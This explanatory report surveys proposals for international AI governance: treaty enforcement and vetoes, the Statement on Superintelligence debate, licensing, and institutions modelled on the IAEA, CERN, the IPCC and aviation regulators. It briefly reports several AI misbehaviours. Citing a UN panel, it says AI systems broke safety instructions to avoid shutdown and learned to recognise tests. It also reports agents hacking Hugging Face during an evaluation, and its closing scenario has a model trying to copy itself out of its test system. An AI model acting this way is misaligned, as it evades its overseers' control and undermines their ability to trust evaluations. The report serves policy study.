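The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, including countries that never signed the treaty being enforced. It imposed sanctions on North Korea after the country had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The council can also authorise force. But these decisions need nine of its 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, can therefore each block any measure against themselves, their companies or their allies.

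A veto can also weaken enforcement that has already begun. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way to stop permanent members of the UN Security Council from using their vetoes to block sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, but this would only bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, although Russia and China disputed its validity. An AI treaty could include a similar rule, but the United States and China, which have vetoes that Iran lacked, would have to agree in advance to penalties against themselves that they could not later block.

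The two MIRI versions differ in who would rule on violations. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a new agency's 15-member council can find a violation by majority vote. The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats but no veto, so the ten elected members could outvote them. The council could therefore rule against the United States or China, which gives both a good reason not to join. The version by Scher and colleagues starts with a council of just those two countries. Both are more likely to accept this arrangement, but the council is also less likely to find either of them in violation.

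### Coalitions and partial enforcement

A coalition of willing states could enforce rules without the Security Council's approval, at least by refusing to trade. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead the coalition. They believe these two could attract nearly every other country and put enough pressure on the rest. They would also consider adding other states with particular leverage over AI to the council.

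Middle-sized powers have some of that leverage, because making advanced chips depends on the Netherlands and Taiwan, and on South Korea for much of the memory. Together, these countries could slow the growth of computing power almost anywhere, though they couldn't switch off the chips already in American and Chinese data centres. They also depend on the United States for their defence, so they would find it very hard to enforce a rule that Washington opposed. A coalition of middle-sized powers could therefore more plausibly enforce an agreement with one or both great powers than without them.

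Scher and colleagues conclude that enforcement has to be global and led by the United States and China. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries had an agreement but nobody enforced it elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They consider neither delay long enough, because they think the research needed to make superintelligence safe could take decades.

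Others would accept a temporary delay. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can build a system that they can verify. On that view, a delay of a couple of years would be useful. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring hardware to be two to five years away. If they are right, an agreement with weak enforcement might last just long enough for engineers to build the tools for a stronger one.

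## Whether international regulation would be desirable

People who agree about how feasible an international agreement is can still disagree about whether it would be desirable. Scher and colleagues think governments don't yet have the political will for their proposed treaty, but want to persuade them. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also doubts that governments would cooperate on a ban, but thinks a ban could be dangerous even if they did. He argued this against MIT professor Max Tegmark in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 debate on Liron Shapira's podcast.

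### The Statement on Superintelligence

Tegmark was defending the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short text released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described this as a ban until the technology can be deployed safely. The statement's wording is stricter, because it would also prohibit a company from developing a superintelligence and keeping it in the laboratory.

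By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names the best-known signatories, including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* lists people who did not sign, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, David Sacks and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. The institute quoted all five alongside the Statement.

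The signatories had different reasons for signing. According to Tegmark, Mullen saw loss of control over AI as a threat to national security, Bannon feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders worried about human dignity. They also disagree about what they signed. One scientist, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The text allows both readings, since it can be seen as a safety rule by someone who thinks scientists will soon learn to control superintelligence, but is in effect a permanent ban for someone who thinks they never will.

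Neither condition has a threshold. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current, unregulated development. Tegmark says that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence", but he seems to have counted everyone outside the 5% as an opponent of racing, including anyone who may have had no opinion.

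Tegmark says the vagueness was deliberate. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports Tegmark's comparison with child labour, which people rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the Statement, sees it as a way for people to learn how many others share their view. That is a reasonable aim for a petition, but it leaves most objections to a treaty unanswered, because those objections are about the details.

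### The argument for a treaty ban

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, made the case for a ban in Persuasion, an online magazine, in June 2026. His argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows how to control AI that is vastly more capable than people. Engineers train these systems on data instead of writing them line by line, so even the developers can't see how they work.
2. If one scientist found a way to control such AI, another company or country could still go ahead without using it.
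3. Only an international prohibition can therefore prevent a catastrophe.
4. Governments can enforce a prohibition now by tracking chips and data centres, but within a few years they may no longer be able to.

Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then form a group of countries with the same ban. The group would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside it who tried to build superintelligence. In September 2026, after a summer of incidents, he urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot" (Miotti, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

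The second step supports international rules more clearly than it supports a ban. If someone found a reliable method of control, a treaty could require every developer to use it. The case for a ban depends mainly on the first step, and on how long developers lack such a method. Miotti's comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than he suggests. He points out that nobody has detonated one in a conflict since 1945, but the nuclear powers achieved this while keeping thousands of warheads, whereas he wants nobody to build the technology at all.

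In a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, former British defence secretary Des Browne (2026) argues that governments need no goodwill towards one another to want a ban, because no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that no one can control. This is hard to dispute if the technology is in fact uncontrollable. But a government that expected to control superintelligence, or thought its rival would, might reasonably see its interests differently.

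Some American legislators want to ban superintelligence without waiting for other countries. A bill from Bernie Sanders and his allies would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). On 2 December 2026, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and also called for a pause in advanced AI development (Mint, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor*, 2026).

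### Licences and safety standards

Several signatories would accept binding rules that let development continue if companies can show that it is safe. In his comment on the Statement, Bengio treats superintelligence as something people might one day build. Before they do, he says, scientists must work out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", and the public must have a much stronger say.

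Tegmark gives the most detailed account of how such rules could work. He wants an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines can be sold. A company would have to convince independent experts that its model would not, for example, overthrow the government or teach terrorists to make biological weapons. The law wouldn't need to define superintelligence, because it would list the harms to prevent. Tegmark compares this to nuclear power, where he says a company can choose its own reactor design but must calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years before it starts building.

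His other example is thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. He describes it as an American disaster, but the FDA had kept the drug off the US market and most of the affected children were born in other countries, which supports his argument better than his own version does.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a stricter version. In his statement on the UN General Assembly (2026), he asks every country to require companies to have a licence both to develop a system and to release it. He also wants criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to AI that improves itself. Countries would shut non-compliant companies out of their markets. National governments could do all this in parallel, without a global authority.

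In practice, a licensing system might work much like a ban. Tegmark says most scientists agree that nobody knows how to control something vastly smarter than people. If so, no company could get a licence for a superintelligence today. The main difference is that a company with good evidence could apply for a licence at any time, whereas under the Statement everyone would have to wait for a scientific consensus and public support.

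Ball doubts that a regulator could apply such a test sensibly. He says aviation officials check thousands of narrow claims, such as whether the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. It is unclear what the equivalent claims would be for a system that can do almost anything. He also expects the regulator's job to grow. If its board included unions and established industries, it might block a useful model because the model would replace workers. Tegmark agrees that this could happen.

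Tegmark and Ball are closer on the narrowest form of regulation. Tegmark would be happy to start by requiring only that companies make a good quantitative case that a model won't overthrow the US government. Ball imagined a law under which the Supreme Court would vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He wouldn't support such a law, but he wouldn't worry about the results, because he thinks the judges would approve every model.

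### What delay would cost

If AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, delaying it would delay those benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, list this among the best arguments for developing AGI quickly. Ball expects that by about 2030 a system could have largely solved mathematics and compressed a century of scientific progress into five or ten years, without threatening anyone. He fears that a legal definition of superintelligence would cover that system too.

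How much delay is worth accepting depends heavily on the danger. Suppose AGI would prevent one in ten of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, so that each year of delay costs 6 million lives. Suppose also that, without a delay, AI has a probability p of killing all 8 billion people. If the delay removes this danger completely, it saves more lives than it costs as long as it is shorter than

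(8,000,000,000 × p) ÷ 6,000,000 = 1,333 × p years

| Danger without a delay (p) | Longest worthwhile delay if it removes all the danger | If it removes a tenth of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 7 weeks | 5 days |
| 1% | 13 years | 16 months |
| 90% | 1,200 years | 120 years |

Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at more than 90% if AI remains unregulated, though losing control needn't mean that everyone dies. With estimates so far apart, they could agree on every other number and still reach opposite conclusions. Neither estimate is well supported. Tegmark relies partly on a paper he wrote with MIT students about one popular method of control, in which AI systems help people to supervise more capable ones. The method failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario, but other methods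 might do better.

The calculation also leaves out future generations, and including them would favour caution if extinction is possible. The figure of one in ten is invented, and Tegmark and Aguirre would say it is too high because specialised AI tools could cure diseases without superintelligence. A delay would then do less harm, if regulators could reliably separate such tools from the systems they want to prevent.

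The last column matters because a delay might not make AI much safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the argument that safety researchers need highly capable models, both to study and to help with the research. If so, slowing AI would slow safety research too. Ball similarly argues that scientists can't agree that superintelligence is safe until someone has built and tested at least large parts of it, which the Statement would seem to forbid.

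### Rules for systems that do not yet exist

The same campaign has defined superintelligence in two ways, which illustrates Ball's complaint about definitions. The Statement describes it as AI that outperforms everyone on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's press release uses "most". A system that was better than anyone at law, programming and mathematics, but worse at managing people, might be illegal only under the second definition. Tegmark's list of harms avoids this problem, but the regulator would still have to decide which models to examine.

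Ball also thinks early rules are hard to undo. He says the FDA developed around trials that measure average results in large groups, which don't suit treatments tailored to one patient's cancer. Reform is difficult because the people who run the trials benefit from the current system. Miotti, by contrast, worries that governments that wait may lose the ability to monitor AI at all. A government can't fully satisfy both men, but it could make early rules easier to undo by having them expire unless legislators renew them.

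In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption that superintelligence should guide policy. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society through inventions and institutions that people control, not as something like a separate species. They warn that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and help society withstand harm from AI.

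They extended the argument in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. It is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks restrictions on companies are justified because AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it has three features:

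- It restricts people because of expected harm instead of demonstrated harm.
- It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal democratic procedures, for example through an emergency declaration.

They think attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading would have all these features and still fail. Nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep control, governments would have to restrict more and more, including models that anyone can download, and might end up deciding what researchers can publish. Even then, a single discovery that made training cheaper could make these controls ineffective.

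Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen the things that AI might be used to attack. Programs that find security flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they became important defensive tools because defenders could use them too. For biological weapons, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures help no matter which model an attacker uses. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change won't be smooth, that schools and hospitals are poorly defended, and that the US government is bad at organising this kind of work.

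Kapoor and Narayanan make a strong case against one country trying to keep AI from everyone else, but a weaker one against a treaty. Rivals catch up within months because they keep training new models, and a treaty that limited training everywhere would stop them too. Training also requires chips, whose supply can be restricted, though better algorithms would make this less effective. A treaty approved by the US Senate would not bypass democratic procedures. It would still restrict people on the basis of expected harm, but Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such restrictions can be justified if the reasons are strong enough.

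Their essay is also mainly about people who misuse AI. That summer, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, which is closer to what Miotti fears. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped the attack, so the incident doesn't refute their argument, but defending every target would be harder if the attackers were much more capable than the defenders.

### Open models

Defenders of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, have a more practical reason to resist strict limits. A treaty that capped training would stop developers from releasing more powerful open-weight models.

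In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, organised a letter supporting open models, and Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also signed it. He argued that these models give developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. A few days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defended wide access to "personal superintelligence", as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports. Both men have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to almost everyone who trains or runs AI. But Kapoor and Narayanan, who don't share Nvidia's interest in selling chips, also see advantages in giving defenders the same tools as attackers.

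Yann LeCun has long argued that heavy regulation would leave a few companies in control of AI. In 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he criticised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for warning about AGI while building the same kinds of systems, according to The Decoder. In July 2026 Amodei called for mandatory safety tests and warned that authoritarian governments could build models more powerful than American ones, but he also wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Simon Willison's Weblog.

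Open models spread power less evenly than their defenders sometimes imply. A small company can download the same model as Microsoft, but Microsoft can run far more copies of it. If AI came to do most scientific research, the owners of the largest data centres would still have a great advantage.

### Whether regulation or a race would concentrate more power

Ball's worst fear about AI is a tyranny in which a small group controls a powerful tool of violence, a middle class has legal privileges, and a large underclass has little say over their own lives. He thinks both licensing and a prohibition with a safety condition would make this more likely. Under the prohibition, he argues, an authorised group would have to build parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe, and would have a monopoly because everyone else would be banned from trying. Sriram Krishnan, another technology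 adviser to Trump, endorsed Ball's criticism, which Mowshowitz summarises as a fear of a "global organization with essentially unchecked power".

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, thinks the lack of regulation is already concentrating power. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, he said that AI was moving power from governments to "a small number of companies and persons", dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said only governments willing to regulate could curb this. Ball also worries about "power imbalances" if AI companies reach market values of $50 trillion, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him in September 2025.

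The disagreement comes largely from different assumptions about who would win a race and who would control the regulator:

| Answer | Who wins the race | Who controls the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation concentrates more power | Nobody wins outright, or a democracy wins and uses its power with restraint | A few officials, established companies or authoritarian governments, with no competitor to check them |
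| A race concentrates more power | One company or government gets far ahead, or AI escapes everyone's control | Many governments, which can forbid projects but don't run one of their own |

If rivals keep matching the best models within months, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, no single developer can dominate the rest. Power could still end up with a handful of companies, and Guterres says the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is already concentrated in two countries. If one developer's AI began to improve itself rapidly, a lead of a few months might make that developer far more powerful than any regulator.

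The assumption that a democracy would win and behave well is also doubtful. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Altman and Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building AGI first. A democratic victory would probably be better than an authoritarian one, but it would give whoever held office, or ran the winning company, power that no president has ever had. Elections would be a weak check on a leader who could use AGI to control the police and the army.

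Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would each have a veto on the Executive Council, which MIRI's *Summary* puts in charge of budgets and policies. The vetoes would make a worldwide dictatorship less likely, but an authoritarian government would have half the votes, and the two countries together could make rules for every other member.

The council's power would grow most if it moved from stopping superintelligence to building it, the last stage of the path that Scher and colleagues describe. This is the monopoly Ball fears. Miotti's plan would give less power to any one body, since each country would enforce the ban at home and no international project would be exempt. Ball said he would have "remained silent" if the Statement had called for superintelligence never to be built, because his main concern was the exception for safe development. A permanent ban would remove that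 exception, but it would give up any benefits that only superintelligence could bring and require governments to keep inspecting the world's chips indefinitely.

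## Which institution or treaty experts propose

People who want international rules for AI often propose an institution modeled on an existing one, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. These comparisons help explain what a new institution would do, but the existing bodies often have less power than proponents suggest.

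### Inspection: the nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure uranium and plutonium and compare the results with each country's records. If the figures don't match, the agency can't punish the country itself, but its board of 35 governments can refer the country to the UN Security Council.

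In *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI called for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. This authority would cover every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. It could also limit how widely they deployed a system and set security requirements for it. Less capable models would be exempt, and each country would still decide what an AI was allowed to say.

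They suggested building up to this in stages, with companies first adopting some of the rules voluntarily and individual countries then putting them into law. They also made an early proposal for pacing AI development. Governments could merge the leading projects into one, or developers could agree to limit how much capabilities grow each year, with the new authority backing the agreement.

Most of these powers go well beyond the IAEA's. The agency publishes safety standards for reactors, but for most purposes they are only advice, and it can't order a government to close a dangerous plant. It also does its most thorough inspections in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China made no such promise, so they choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors and keep their weapons laboratories closed. An AI authority with the same rules would have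 the least access in the two countries that train nearly all the leading models.

A more common objection is that software, unlike uranium, isn't scarce. If someone steals a kilogram of uranium, an inspector can notice that it's missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, and a fast 10-gigabit connection can transmit that in less than 15 minutes.

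OpenAI's leaders anticipated part of this objection and proposed tracking computing power and energy use. That makes sense for training, which needs thousands of scarce chips. But a finished model can run on far fewer, so a thief wouldn't need a large data centre. An AI inspectorate would therefore be most useful before and during training, whereas nuclear inspectors can still look for missing material years later.

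A month before OpenAI's proposal, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Anka Reuel called for an International Agency for AI in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*. The agency would be neutral and non-profit, with support from governments, technology companies, charities and academics. They were worried about present problems such as cybercrime and election misinformation as well as later ones. Marcus also wanted to spare companies a mass of conflicting laws. He counted 37 countries that had legislated on AI in the previous year, "each of them doing their own thing", according to Fox News' *Do we need a UN for AI?*

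This agency would have a broader job than the one OpenAI proposes, which makes it more controversial. The Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* objects that a government with such powers could monitor how people use AI and punish uses it hadn't approved. An agency that fights misinformation does have to judge what people and machines say. OpenAI's version avoids most of this problem because it leaves the regulation of speech to individual countries.

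### Joint research: the CERN model

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. Neither the United States nor China is a member, although physicists from both countries work there.

"A CERN for AI" can mean several things. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a European institution, partly to strengthen the EU's economy. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has sketched a different version. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he slightly prefers the term "CERN for AI" to "Manhattan Project for AI", but says both could refer to various things. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, any version would need its own data centres or other computing resources,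 and staff to manage relations with companies and governments. It could give researchers from poorer countries access to computing power that they lack at home.

Demis Hassabis has long wanted to combine several kinds of international body. International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reports his support for bodies like CERN and the UN climate panel. By April 2025 he was calling for a CERN-style centre for AGI research and an overseer like the IAEA, according to DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025). The combination makes sense because a research centre could work out how to build AGI safely, and inspectors could then make other developers use its methods, which the centre couldn't do itself. A scientific panel could tell governments how far the research had got.

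The main difficulty with the laboratory is competition from companies. CERN has no commercial rivals because there is little profit in discovering particles. An AI laboratory would have to compete for staff and chips with some of the richest companies in the world, unless governments made those companies join. It would also struggle to follow CERN's rule that results must be published. If its researchers discovered that a model could design a new virus, they would have to keep the details secret, and member countries might then disagree about who should see them.

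The LessWrong memo *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that campaigners should push for an inspectorate instead. On this view, governments don't have to wait for researchers to solve the technical problems. The EU passed its AI Act before anyone had defined every technical threshold. The ozone treaties are a good precedent for signing first and setting limits later. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer in the 1985 Vienna Convention, but didn't limit any chemicals until the 1987 Montreal Protocol. However, the ozone problem was easier because manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, and no one yet knows of a safe substitute for an uncontrollable superintelligence.

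### Shared assessment: the climate model

Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, including Eric Schmidt and Dario Amodei, called for a panel on AI similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The IPCC summarises published research in cycles of roughly five to seven years, and governments approve the wording of its main summaries line by line.

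The UN General Assembly created such a panel in 2025. Its 40 members, including two from the United States and two from China, serve in a personal capacity. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel is allowed to inform policy but not to prescribe it.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July, warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that in laboratory tests AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It adds that governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 and shorter briefs on particular topics as AI develops, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

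The AI panel works much faster than the climate panel, partly because its members have full control of the text. But climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, while much of the best evidence about frontier AI belongs to the companies that build it, and the AI panel has no power to demand it. The panel itself says that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that the institutions that could do so independently "remain embryonic". It can therefore give a small country a better summary of public information, but it can't independently check a developer's claims.

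The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, as CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports. The meeting's purpose was to discuss cooperation rather than negotiate rules. Its co-chairs listed four areas of agreement in their summary, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes:

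- AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Countries remain unequal in computing power, data and skills.
- Developers and governments must protect human rights, especially those of children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these points would limit what anyone builds. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed more practical results for the first two meetings, including a mechanism to make national rules compatible and a paper on how the many existing institutions could work together. There is still time for both, as the next meeting is in New York in May 2027. In an interview with UN News (2026), Ressa said that the UN could provide a multilateral solution but asked, "will its Member States move?"

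### Why the UN has not proposed a regulator

The panel and the Dialogue follow recommendations in *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report that 39 UN advisers published in September 2024. The advisers also recommended an exchange for technical standards, a fund to help poorer countries and a small AI office inside the UN. They considered an international agency with stronger powers but did not recommend one at that stage. They wrote that governments might need an institution able to monitor, verify and enforce rules if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

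They were cautious about proposing a regulator because the problem they saw was that many countries had been left out. Of the seven international AI initiatives they examined outside the UN, seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 took part in none. A regulator would not have fixed that, and governments would have struggled to agree on its powers while scientists still disagreed about the risks. A panel to assess the evidence and a meeting open to every country were more obvious remedies.

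The advisers' condition has arguably now been met. The preliminary report describes AI capabilities as concentrated in a few firms and countries, and warns that poor risk management could lead to catastrophe. Less than two weeks after it came out, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the UN does not appear to have formally reconsidered creating an agency. The panel can't recommend one without prescribing policy, and the co-chairs of the Dialogue described the UN as a "convening platform". Any proposal for a regulator would also meet the American opposition described earlier. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that Michael Kratsios had already expressed that opposition at the Security Council in September 2025.

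### Common standards: the aviation model

The International Civil Aviation Organization sets minimum safety standards, but national authorities inspect the aircraft and license the pilots. Countries recognise one another's certificates if they meet these standards. The organisation audits national authorities and can publicise their failings, but it can't ground a plane. A government that distrusts another country's inspectors can keep that country's airlines out.

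Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues adapted this model in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or individual AI models. To get a certificate, a country would have to regulate its own developers to an agreed standard. Other countries could refuse to import goods made with an uncertified country's AI, or to sell that country chips. This would give governments a reason to join, and international inspectors would not have to visit every laboratory.

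At the Dialogue in Geneva, Costa Rica suggested a more gradual start. Before the 2027 meeting, countries would agree on terms, categories of risk and ways of reporting incidents. They would also prepare to recognise one another's testing, auditing and certification, according to a UN transcript. This would help companies because a model could pass one set of tests instead of dozens.

Hassabis would start with a single country. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, proposes an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). This is a private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers under government supervision. The AI version would work as follows:

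1. The body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model that reaches them counts as a frontier model.
2. Developers voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, and experts test them for dangerous abilities and signs of deception.
3. Once the tests work well, a model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown among the leading developers.

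The rules could also apply to foreign and open models, but less capable models would be exempt. Hassabis hopes other countries would then develop shared standards from the American ones. The plan would need much less agreement between governments than his earlier proposal, which combined a laboratory with inspectors. But the only incentive he offers foreign developers is access to the American market, as ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out. A Chinese company that sells mainly at home could ignore the rules, and China's government instead wants a global organisation open to every country.

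All these plans depend on tests that regulators can trust. AI testers have much less evidence to work from than aviation engineers, who know how metal wears out and can learn from decades of accidents, and the UN panel reports that leading models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Countries would also have trouble sharing the tests. Each would want to see how the others had tested a model before accepting the result, but the more people knew the questions, the easier it would be for developers to train a model to pass. Hassabis wants the standards body to write secret tests for that reason. An international version would probably need a small group of testers from several countries who could see the questions and keep them secret.

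Aircraft also have to land, so local authorities can turn them away, but a company can use a dangerous model inside its own data centre without ever applying to sell it abroad. Pre-release tests come too late to prevent accidents during development, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

### One treaty, a pact or a patchwork

These bodies could all belong to one system under a worldwide treaty. The United States and China could instead make their own pact, or governments could continue with many separate laws, agreements and institutions.

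| Arrangement | Speed | Reach | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty for all | Slow. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took nine years to negotiate and another 12 to enter into force | Potentially every country | Reluctant countries can bargain the terms down |
| US–China pact | Faster. The first agreements limiting American and Soviet nuclear missiles took about two and a half years | About 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, but no other country | Potentially strong, though either country can end it |
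| Patchwork | Parts can start at once | Uneven, with gaps between the parts | Ranges from voluntary promises to national laws with fines |

The 90% comes from estimates in the preliminary report that the United States has 75% of this computing power and China 15%. A pact between the two countries could therefore cover most of the frontier quickly. But the other 190 or so countries would not have consented to it, and if it held the two leaders back, developers elsewhere would have time to catch up.

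Speed is important because a limit on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms kept becoming three times more efficient each year, as in the trend Scher and colleagues cite, developers would need only about a sixteenth as much computing power for the same result after two and a half years of talks. After nine years, they would need about one part in 20,000. Negotiators could reduce this problem by letting a technical body revise the limit. Under a similar rule in the Montreal Protocol, a large enough majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits bind every member without a new treaty.

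Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed the case for a central body in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), using the history of other international institutions. A central organisation would have more political weight and would save effort, particularly for small countries that can't afford to send experts to a dozen different meetings. It could also stop governments and companies from taking each issue to whichever institution suits them best, a practice known as forum shopping.

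However, large organisations can be slow and hard to reform. They also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership, because strict rules deter countries from joining. Even forum shopping can help, because it lets a group of ambitious countries go ahead elsewhere if one reluctant government blocks progress. Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design matters most. A good central body covering closely related issues could help, but a bad one that nobody could reform might be worse than none. They expected the patchwork to last for the time being and recommended monitoring whether its parts began to work together.

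The evidence since then is not very encouraging. The UN panel counts dozens of governance tools in use around the world and describes them as fragmented, with few attempts to measure whether they work. That supports the case for more coordination, but it doesn't show that a single organisation would do better. The choice may depend on what the institution is meant to do. Every country can join a scientific assessment, because joining requires little of them and the report is still useful if some governments ignore it. A limit on AI training could fail if either the United States or China stayed out, but the absence of a country without advanced chips would weaken it much less.

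### A dangerous model in a laboratory

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in three months. Its researchers find that the model can guide an untrained person through making a deadly virus and has tried to copy itself out of the test system. The managers keep quiet because they hope to fix the problem. A worried engineer tells the government.

Only the company's own government could do much on the first day. If its laws allowed, it could order the company to disconnect the model, guard the files and let officials in. American officials temporarily banned exports of two Anthropic models in 2026 over security concerns, which shows that they can move quickly. Other governments would depend on being told. Other countries appeared surprised when Anthropic and OpenAI delayed wide releases under American pressure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to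 back global AI watchdog* (2026). If the company were American or Chinese, its government could use the planned US–China channel to warn the other, but neither could use it to demand an inspection.

An inspectorate might arrive within days if a treaty gave it access. Under OpenAI's 2023 proposal, it could restrict the model's deployment and require better security. With only the IAEA's powers, it would report the matter to its board and perhaps to the Security Council, where the company's government might have a veto. The MIRI draft would ban training runs as large as those behind today's leading models, to prevent the situation altogether.

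Hassabis's standards body might not learn about a model with a dangerous ability for two months, because developers would submit their models no more than 30 days before release. Its testers could then look for the ability and check whether other developers were close to achieving it. Once the tests became compulsory, they could also keep the model off the American market. Under a system based on aviation regulation, other countries could refuse to accept the model, but the company could keep using it in its own country.

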